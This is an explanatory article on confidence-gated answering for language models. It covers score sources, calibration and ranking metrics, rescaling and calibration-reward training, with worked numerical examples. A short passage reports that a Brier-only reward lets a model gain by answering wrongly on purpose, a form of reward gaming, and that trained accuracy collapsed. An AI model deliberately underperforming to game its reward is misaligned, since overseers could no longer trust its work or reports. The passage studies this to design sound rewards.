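# Confidence-gated answering with language models: when a threshold on confidence can be relied on

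## How a confidence gate works

A confidence gate is a rule for deciding whether to release an automated answer. The system gives each answer a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. If the score reaches a threshold, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, it either declines to answer (abstention) or passes the question to a person (escalation).

Developers put such gates around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that a company without a gate must either act on every answer, errors included, or have staff check every answer, which limits the system to the speed of the staff. A gate is a compromise between the two, and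 how well it works depends mostly on the score. Even a threshold as high as 0.9 stops no errors if the wrong answers score 0.93.

The idea dates back to Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which dealt with machines that read printed characters, some of them too worn or smudged to identify. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. An alternative version minimised errors for a fixed rate of rejection. Later researchers applied this "reject option" to many other kinds of classifier, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep neural networks, which include today's language models. They left a trained image classifier unchanged and added a rule that rejected the images with the lowest confidence. On ImageNet,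 a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier with this rule answered almost 60% of the test images. When it answered, the right label was missing from its five best guesses at most 2% of the time, a limit that held with 99.9% probability. Two years later, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a classifier and its reject option together, but a typical gate on a language model still follows the 2017 design, adding a score and a threshold to an unchanged model.

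### One question through the gate

Suppose a shopper asks an electronics retailer's help assistant whether she can return headphones she opened three weeks ago. The assistant searches the retailer's documents and fetches the passages that match best, perhaps the general returns policy and a page of exceptions for items worn in the ear. The language model then receives the question and the passages and drafts an answer saying that she can return the headphones within 30 days. Generating an answer from documents fetched for the question is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

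Nobody outside the system has seen the draft yet. A scoring step now attaches a number to it, say 0.93, and the gate compares that number with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.90 the shopper gets the answer. At 0.95 she gets an apology, or a place in the queue for an employee. In symbols, with $s(x)$ for the score on question $x$ and $\theta$ for the threshold, the gate is

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{release}) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \theta,\\ 0 \ (\text{withhold}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

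The gate does not edit the draft or look anything up. If the model overlooked the exception for in-ear items, that 0.93 is the only safeguard against the shopper receiving the wrong answer. The deployer chooses the threshold, and can derive it from how bad a wrong answer is compared with a withheld one, or fit it on questions whose answers someone has already judged.

A gate can also err by withholding a correct answer. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested gates on typed decision interfaces, which take a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. In one test, the model had to pick the intent of the request "hey siri what's the time" from 59 possibilities. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna picked the correct intent in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. A gate set at 0.9 therefore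 accepted the English answer but sent the other two, also correct, to a person.

### Where the score comes from

Alves and Vermeersch note that a language model does not compute, as it writes, the probability that its finished answer is correct. Developers have to build the confidence score from something else.

The cheapest raw material is token probability. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns each token a probability given all the text before it. For an answer of $T$ tokens with probabilities $q_1$ to $q_T$, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

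$$Q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T.$$

The product of the token probabilities, $Q$, shrinks as an answer gets longer, so practitioners often use the geometric mean, $Q^{1/T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Five tokens at 0.9 each have a product of 0.59 and a geometric mean of 0.9. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that token probabilities are the only confidence signal that exists by construction, since every other kind takes an extra step to obtain or interpret.

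Token probability, though, measures how expected the wording was, which depends on other things besides whether the answer is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The mean token score was 0.149 when the answers followed the bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers by score also changed, so the difference was not just a change of scale. A developer who moves or rewords the prompt may need a new threshold.

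Many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, but a gate can instead use stated confidence, a number that the model writes out on request. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the researchers show the model the question and its own full response, ask for a score from 0 to 100, and divide it by 100. The experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced stated confidence to an assessment that forms inside the model right after the answer and carries information beyond the token probabilities. But stated confidence tends to cluster near the maximum. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

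Developers who can see token probabilities have a way to get a finer scale out of the same request. They ask the model whether its proposed answer is true or false, and instead of the word it writes they read the probabilities of both words. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute

$$s = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

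where each $\ell$ is the model's raw output for that word before conversion into a probability. The literature calls this score P(True). Tokenisers complicate it slightly, because "True" with a leading space or in capitals is a separate token, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the common variants. The same trick works on numbers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the score is an average over the ten possible first digits of the stated confidence, each weighted by its probability.

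Agreement among repeated samples can be measured without access to probabilities. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the wording, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If seven of ten answers agree, the score is 0.7. Researchers also combine this score with others. *On the Pitfalls* groups four samples per question by default, then averages the stated confidence within the largest group. Each sample requires another full run of the model, so more samples take more computation, but using only a few makes the score coarse (with four, it can only be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). As Terven and colleagues mention, the method also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because the answers all agree and the score is 1.

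A judge is a separate model call that reads the question and the answer and grades the answer. It can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one, and either way its biases affect the score. Alves and Vermeersch used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to write and judge the answers. Over 10,705 answers, the judge gave only 13 distinct scores, and the model stated only 8 distinct confidence values alongside its answers. With so few values, moving a threshold slightly either changes nothing or releases a large block of answers at once.

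Finally, a developer with access to the model's weights can train a classifier on its internal states. At each token a language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which it derives the next token. Alves and Vermeersch took the 2,304 numbers at the last token of the answer, rescaled them into a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and fitted one weight to each plus a constant:

$$s = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b).$$

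A confidence score can come from a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal representations. Probes take little compute to run, but they have to learn their weights from graded answers, which can be produced automatically by comparison with reference answers. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) uses the way the representation builds up from layer to layer, on the grounds that similar final representations can come from very different paths. Probes can miss errors that the model repeats consistently, as the one in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) did. For models behind a commercial interface, Alves and Vermeersch trained a substitute for the probe that uses only the text of the question, the context and the answer.

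### How to measure a gate

Say a gate faces $N$ questions and releases $C$ correct answers and $E$ wrong ones. Two fractions describe what it did:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{released error rate} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

Coverage is the share of all questions whose answers the gate releases. The released error rate, called selective risk in the technical literature, is the share of released answers that are wrong. Neither measure is very informative alone. For example, a gate that releases no answers makes no errors, though its released error rate is undefined because the denominator is zero.

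Each threshold gives a coverage and a released error rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds yields the risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. An uninformative score produces a flat curve, because withholding a random 40% of the answers leaves the error rate among the rest about the same. With a useful score, the error rate falls as the gate becomes stricter. A deployer can use the curve to find the most coverage possible at the highest tolerable error rate, or the lowest error rate possible at a given coverage.

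The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Whether the numbers themselves mean anything is a matter of calibration. A score is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it takes,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s = p) = p,$$

so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. When scores run higher than the share of answers that prove correct, the score is overconfident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into $M$ bands by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each band $B_m$, and weights the gaps by the number of answers:

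$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The best possible ECE is zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the value depends on how the confidence bands are drawn. A low overall ECE can also hide poor calibration on some kinds of request. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of typed decision models, reports one model with an ECE of 0.045 over all its Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of that difference is an artefact of group size, since ECE tends to be higher in small groups, but not all of it.

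Ranking has its own summary, the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a plot, but the value has a plain meaning. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random; the AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-}).$$

Here $s^{+}$ is the score of the correct answer and $s^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The typed decision models in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* scored well, between 0.80 and 0.96, but one of them, TypeSafe AI's Jev, still got 6 of 819 Portuguese answers wrong at a confidence of 0.97 or more. AUROC also depends on how a developer extracts the score. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged token probabilities over the answer alone, the AUROC was 0.80, but it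 dropped to 0.64 when they included the formatting and the longer explanation around the answer.

### One thousand questions, three scores

Calibration and ranking are easy to confuse because a very good confidence score has both. To see the difference, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and we rate the same answers with three different confidence scores.

Score A is a pure case of flat confidence, with a value of 0.8 for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers are correct, but it is useless for gating. Any threshold up to 0.8 releases all 1,000 answers, including the 200 errors, and any higher threshold releases none. Every pair of answers ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

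Score B gives 0.99 to 600 answers, of which 570 are correct, and 0.93 to the other 400, of which 230 are correct. The true shares are 95% and 57.5%, so score B is slightly overconfident in the upper group and severely overconfident in the lower one. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.4 \times 0.355 = 0.166$. It still tends to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Of the 160,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one scores higher in 96,900 and ties in 56,200, which gives an AUROC of 0.78 when ties count as half. With a threshold of 0.95, the system releases 600 answers, 30 of them wrong, and with a threshold of 0.90 it releases all 1,000, 200 of them wrong. If the reply about the headphones came from this system, its score of 0.93 would put it in the group where 170 of 400 answers are wrong.

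Score C ranks the answers in the same order as score B, but its values, 0.95 and 0.575, are the true probabilities that the answers are correct. A threshold of 0.90 now releases 600 answers, 30 of which are wrong.

| Score | Values | ECE | AUROC | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for all | 0 | 0.50 | none released | none released | 1,000 released, 200 wrong |
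| B | 0.99 for 600, 0.93 for 400 | 0.166 | 0.78 | 600 released, 30 wrong | 1,000 released, 200 wrong | 1,000 released, 200 wrong |
| C | 0.95 for 600, 0.575 for 400 | 0 | 0.78 | 600 released, 30 wrong | 600 released, 30 wrong | 600 released, 30 wrong |

Scores B and C have the same risk-coverage curve, with 5% error at 60% coverage and 20% error at full coverage. A deployer who knows where to set the threshold therefore does equally well with either. But a deployer who sets it at 0.90, expecting that to mean "at least 90% sure", gets 30 errors from score C and 200 from score B. A lookup table can correct this kind of overconfidence by changing 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.93 to 0.575, which converts B into C. No such table helps score A, because it would change every 0.8 to the same new value.

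Even the best setting here withholds some correct answers. Yao and colleagues calculate their share of all questions as overall accuracy minus coverage times the accuracy of the released answers. Here that share is $0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.23$, or 230 correct answers per 1,000 questions, which staff may have to handle.

Some real scores are close to these simplified examples. The stated confidence in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment resembles score A. Its ECE of 0.07 tied for the lowest among the methods they compared, but its AUROC was near chance. With a threshold of 0.5, it released almost every answer, and 82% of the released answers were correct, against 80% of all answers. The probe on hidden states had a much worse ECE, 0.22, but an AUROC of about 0.88. At the same threshold, 95% of its released answers were correct, though it held back about a quarter of the correct answers. In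 this test, a deployer who chose between the two by ECE would have picked the stated confidence, which was the worse score for a gate. Nearly all the questions came from a single reading-comprehension dataset, so the results are weak evidence about other uses.

Terven and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 2,000 trivia questions give a real example of the step from B to C. They averaged results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. With the raw P(True) score, the gate released answers to 71.0% of the questions, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. They then recalibrated the score on 500 graded questions, which left its AUROC at 0.779, and kept the same thresholds. The error rate among released answers fell to 23.0%, and coverage fell to 20.2%. Almost all of that coverage came from the lower threshold. At 0.85, the recalibrated score released only two answers out of 2,000, while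 a new scorer, trained to tell right answers from wrong ones and with a mean AUROC of 0.852, released 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

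## The case for calibrated confidence

Recalibration lowered the released error rate in Terven and colleagues' test without changing how well the score ranked the answers. Advocates of calibration find this unsurprising, because someone who sets a threshold of 0.9 means "at least 90% likely to be correct", and the gate applies that standard only if the scores are probabilities.

Suppose the score is calibrated at every value it takes. The share of released answers that are correct then equals their average score, and because no released answer scores below $\theta$, the average can't be below $\theta$ either:

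$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s \ge \theta) = \mathbb{E}[\,s \mid s \ge \theta\,] \ge \theta.$$

With a calibrated score and a threshold of 0.90, the expected accuracy of released answers is at least 90%, and usually higher. In the thousand-question example, it was 95% for score C. The deployer can also forecast the number of errors without further grading by adding up $1-s$ over the released answers. This gives the correct number for score C, 600 × 0.05 = 30, but only 34 for the overconfident score B at the same threshold, when the true number is 200.

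Real scores are only roughly calibrated, but the ECE limits how far the accuracy can fall short. If the threshold sits on the edge of a band, the gaps among the released answers can't add up to more than the whole ECE, so

$$\text{accuracy of released answers} \ge \theta - \frac{\text{ECE}}{\text{coverage}}.$$

If a system releases answers to half the questions, their accuracy can fall below the stated confidence by at most 6 percentage points on average with an ECE of 0.03, but by as much as 42 with an ECE of 0.21. The bound applies only to the kind of question used to measure the ECE. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, likewise concludes that calibration lets a deployer set a threshold directly from the risk they can tolerate, but only for one task at a time.

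### Setting the threshold from costs

Let a review by an employee cost $r$ and a released error cost $w$, and assume that the employee always gets the answer right and that a released correct answer costs nothing. Releasing an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected cost of $(1-p)w$. Withholding it costs $r$. Release is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,w < r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{r}{w}.$$

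If a review costs $r = 5$ and an error costs $w = 50$, the threshold is 0.90. If an error costs 500, it is 0.99. If employees also get a share $e$ of answers wrong, at the same cost per error, the threshold falls to $1 - r/w - e$. A retailer could use the first threshold for questions about opening hours and the second for questions about product safety, and change either one when the costs change, without retraining the scorer or ranking the answers again.

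The formula is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. Here is what the three scores from the earlier example would cost over 1,000 questions if the deployer followed it:

| Score | AUROC | Error costs 50, threshold 0.90 | Error costs 500, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8 for every answer) | 0.50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| B (overconfident) | 0.78 | 10,000 | 17,000 |
| C (calibrated) | 0.78 | 3,500 | 5,000 |

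With score A, the gate releases no answers, so the cost is that of having staff review everything. When errors cost 50, score B costs twice as much as full review and at least as much as having no gate, even though it ranks the answers exactly as well as score C. A deployer with graded answers could discover that score B needs a threshold of 0.95 at this error cost, but this requires measuring how often answers at each score are correct, which is most of the work of calibrating the score.

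Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense made the general version of this argument in September 2026. Raising all of a model's confidence scores by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged, so they consider AUROC less interpretable than a calibration measure and "less useful for deployment". In their view, two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one has scores that flag the other 10%. They found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although OpenAI had discussed calibration in its report on GPT-4. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score.

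Their position paper has no new experiments. Flagging the 10% of answers that are wrong takes good ranking as well as calibration. They acknowledge that anyone can push the ECE towards zero by using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence score for every answer, as score A does. The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared gap between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and it is lowest when the scores are the true probabilities. In the example it is 0.126 for score C, 0.160 for A and 0.178 for B (lower is better), the same order as their costs when an error costs 50.

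### The same threshold as an exam penalty

Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arrived at an equivalent rule from the scoring of tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they tabulated, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer also scores zero there, so a model does best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target $t$ in the question, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. A model with probability $p$ of being correct then expects to score

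$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering. Multiplying by $1-t$ turns this into $p - t$, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 at a target of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 at 0.9.

This is the cost rule in different units. Compared with a review, releasing a correct answer saves $r$ and releasing a wrong one loses $w - r$. With $r = 5$ and $w = 50$, the loss of 45 is 9 times the gain of 5, which matches the penalty at a threshold of 0.9.

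The proposal depends on telling the model the confidence target. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers more readily scores better at some penalties, one that abstains more readily scores better at others, and no imperfect model is best at all of them. Once the target is included in the question, the optimal policy at every target is to answer whenever the probability of being correct is above it. Following that policy requires a good estimate of the probability, which the penalty encourages but does not provide.

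### Rescaling an existing score

The easiest way to get calibrated scores is to correct the ones a system already produces. Developers collect questions whose answers someone has already judged right or wrong (a labelled check set) and use them to fit a map from raw scores to corrected ones, typically one of three standard maps.

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, the temperature $T$. It converts the score $c$ into log-odds, $\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, divides by $T$, and converts the result back into a probability with the function $\sigma$ introduced earlier:

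$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad T > 0.$$

A score of 0.93 has log-odds of 2.59. Dividing this by a temperature of 2 gives 1.29, which corresponds to a probability of 0.78. Temperatures above 1 pull scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 push them towards 0 or 1. The developer tries a range of temperatures and keeps the one with the smallest calibration error on the check set.

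One number is often too few. To turn score B into score C, the value 0.99 has to become 0.95, which takes a temperature of about 1.6, and 0.93 has to become 0.575, which takes about 8.6. Platt scaling adds a second number, a constant $b$ that shifts all the log-odds up or down, alongside a slope $a$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

This is a logistic regression of correctness on the log-odds of the raw score. With $a \approx 1.32$ and $b \approx -3.10$, it turns score B into score C.

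Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one, and it uses no fixed formula. It groups the graded answers by score and gives each group the share of its answers that were correct. Where a higher score has a lower share, it merges the two groups and gives both their joint average. If answers scored 0.80 were 70% correct and an equal number scored 0.85 were 64% correct, both get 0.67. Score B's two groups are already in order, so the method yields score C's values. After merging, answers that used to have different scores tie, so a gate can no longer separate them with any threshold. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct confidence values to about 5 on average.

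Temperature scaling has a limit that tuning cannot remove. For example, a small model answering hard questions can give every answer a score above 0.5 but get fewer than half of them right.

1. If $c > 0.5$, then $c/(1-c) > 1$, so the log-odds are positive.
2. Dividing a positive number by a positive $T$ leaves it positive.
3. $\sigma$ of a positive number is above 0.5, so every corrected score is still above 0.5, and so is their average.
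4. The ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps in all the bands, which can't come to less than the gap between the overall averages. Therefore

$$\text{ECE} \ge \overline{\hat{c}} - \text{acc} > 0.5 - \text{acc}.$$

Raising the temperature brings the scores closer to 0.5 but never below it. Shen, who proves this, also observed the limit in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly. Temperature scaling cut the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.262, just above the method's minimum of 0.245. Platt scaling, which adds a constant that can push log-odds below zero and so scores below 0.5, cut it to 0.030. The scores still separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. Critics have this kind of case in mind when they object that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for a good gate.

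### Training a model to state probabilities

A rescaling map is fitted to one model on one kind of question. Some researchers instead train the model to state calibrated confidence, hoping that the calibration will carry over to new questions. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound answer.

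Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from that reward. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer, $z = 0$ for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

A correct answer at full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one at full confidence earns −1. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out to

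$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The first grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR.

The reward needs its correctness part because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only the Brier penalty, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four datasets. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty in RLCR makes deliberate errors worthwhile whenever $p$ is below one half. On one dataset, accuracy with the doubled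 penalty was 10% on the hardest questions and 53% on the easiest, compared with 21% and 63% when only correctness was rewarded.

Tan and colleagues also connect this kind of training to the exam penalty. A model that states confidence $c$ can be treated as sitting the exam at every target $t$ at once, answering at all targets below $c$ and declining above it. They prove that a weighted sum of the results rewards both accurate confidence and best effort, as long as the weights are positive and the sum is finite. The weighting $2(1-t)$ gives $1-(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Other weightings penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which is useful where released errors do serious harm. In most of their experiments, the trained models leaned in the expected direction.

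Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Training with RLCR instead of on correctness alone lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and barely changed accuracy (62.1% with RLCR, 63.0% without). On mathematics, it lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the gain came from the reward, since prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on the multi-paragraph questions to 0.34.

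The RLCR model was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar material, with an average ECE of 0.21 on six datasets unlike the multi-paragraph questions it was trained on. This is a big improvement on the correctness-trained model's 0.46, but by the bound above it is still far too large for a threshold to be reliable. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error is often high outside the training domain, and that the model may still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

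The later paper *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* traces the problem to before reinforcement learning begins. Three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and training can reward only the values that a model produces. The paper proves that the push towards a confidence value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model states it. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. From an easier to a harder mathematics test, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

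Their remedy is a round of ordinary fine-tuning beforehand. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then train on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low confidence is no longer rare. With this fine-tuning, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other kinds of question, and AUROC rose modestly on both. Four other training methods also improved, including one from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026). That paper proves that in an overconfident model, the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, so its method separates the two. Without the fine-tuning, that method's ECE outside mathematics was 0.324, no better than RLCR's 0.312.

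Other variants change what the model reports. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated values still cluster after training with calibration rewards, and replaces the written number with a readout that training can adjust directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) drops the stated number and uses agreement among sampled answers as the confidence score. Its reward favours correct answers that agree with the model's other attempts and wrong answers that don't. With this method, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged an ECE of 0.108 and an AUROC of 0.834 over four question-answering datasets, compared with 0.163 and 0.702 with RLCR.

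That comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its score draws on 16 samples per question while RLCR's is a single stated number. The untrained models have the same advantage, since Yu and colleagues also scored them by agreement among 16 samples. Still, on all three models they tried, RLCR had a lower average ECE than the untrained model but also a lower AUROC, and withholding the least confident answers first was less effective at removing errors with RLCR's scores.

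## The case for ranking answers correctly

Yu and colleagues found that calibration training lowered the ECE but worsened the ranking of the answers. This doesn't surprise researchers who judge a gate by its ranking, because a gate only compares each score with a threshold. Suppose every correct answer scores 0.4 and every wrong one 0.3. These scores are far from the true probabilities of 1 and 0, yet a threshold of 0.35 releases all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

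The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats correct ranking as a weaker requirement than calibration, but one that is enough for filtering out uncertain cases with a threshold. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a practical reason to measure ranking alone. Stated confidence is often distorted and agreement among samples is coarse, so a measure that treats the numbers as literal probabilities would penalize scores that still rank the answers well.

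### Why rescaling adds no options

Replacing every score $s(x)$ with $f(s(x))$, where $f$ is any strictly increasing function, does not change which sets of answers the gate can release.

1. If $s(x) \ge \theta$, then $f(s(x)) \ge f(\theta)$, and if $s(x) < \theta$, then $f(s(x)) < f(\theta)$. A threshold of $f(\theta)$ on the new scores therefore releases the same answers as $\theta$ did on the old ones.
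2. Now take any threshold on the new scores that releases at least one answer, and let $m$ be the lowest old score among the released answers. Every answer with an old score of $m$ or more also passes, because its new score is at least $f(m)$, and no answer below $m$ passes. A threshold of $m$ on the old scores releases the same set.

Each set has a fixed number of correct and wrong answers, so the risk-coverage curve and the AUROC stay the same too. This is why scores B and C from the thousand-question example share a curve. Recalibration only changes the threshold that gives each option.

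The proof covers Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling of a single score. Isotonic regression can merge scores, which may remove gating options but never adds any. Temperature scaling can reorder answers only when it is applied to the probabilities of several answer choices at once. For example, a model might give the three choices on one question probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and those on another 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.57, so the second question now ranks above the first. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, note that such swaps can improve a gate slightly.

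*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measures a gate against perfect ordering, in which every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. With 800 correct answers out of 1,000, perfect ordering gives 100% accuracy up to 80% coverage, and $0.8/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. At 60% coverage, scores B and C fall 5 percentage points short of it. No confidence score can do better than perfect ordering on the same model's answers. For example, 95% accuracy at 90% coverage would require 855 correct answers, and the model has produced only 800. The paper recommends checking whether perfect ordering would meet the target before comparing confidence scores.

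Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to causes including questions with no predictable answer, a model too weak for the task, poor ranking, and data that differ from the training data. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because it reorders the predictions. Most of their experiments used images or synthetic data, but the proof above also applies to language models.

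### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The usual summary of a gate's whole range of options is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Sort the $N$ answers from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the top $i$ for every $i$, and average:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{errors among the } i \text{ most confident answers}}{i}.$$

A lower AURC is better. With ties in random order, the AURC is 0.200 for score A, 0.085 for scores B and C, and 0.022 for a perfect ordering. Unlike AUROC, AURC also depends on the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model can have a lower AURC without ranking its answers any better.

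*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports both kinds of measure for one system. Isotonic regression cut the system's ECE from 0.325 to 0.164 and its AURC from 0.079 to 0.076. The paper describes the lower AURC as better error discrimination, but a change this small could come from how answers with newly tied scores happened to be ordered.

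### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the average squared gap between score and outcome, mixes calibration and ranking. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) credits Murphy, writing in 1973, with the first formula to separate them. Group the answers by score. Let group $k$ hold a share $w_k$ of the answers, with score $s_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar a$ be the overall accuracy. Within a group, the average squared gap is

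$$a_k(1-s_k)^2 + (1-a_k)s_k^2 = (s_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k).$$

Averaging over the groups and rearranging the last term gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (s_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability, despite its name, is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution increases as the groups differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right.

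For score A there is a single group, with a score and an accuracy of 0.8, so reliability and resolution are both zero. For score C, reliability is zero as well, but resolution is

$$0.6\,(0.95-0.8)^2 + 0.4\,(0.575-0.8)^2 = 0.034.$$

| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| B | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.160 | 0.178 |
| C | 0 | 0.034 | 0.160 | 0.126 |

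A and C are equally well calibrated and differ only in resolution. B and C differ only in reliability. A strictly increasing rescaling keeps the groups intact, so it can change only the reliability term.

However, *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution doesn't show whether the higher scores go to the better answers. If we swap the two values of score C, its resolution is still 0.034, but a gate with a threshold between them now releases the 400 worse answers and withholds the 600 better ones. The swap lowers the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.22. When scores take many values, researchers also have to sort them into bands, and the formula then holds only approximately. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the stated confidence values were off by 0.003 to 0.006.

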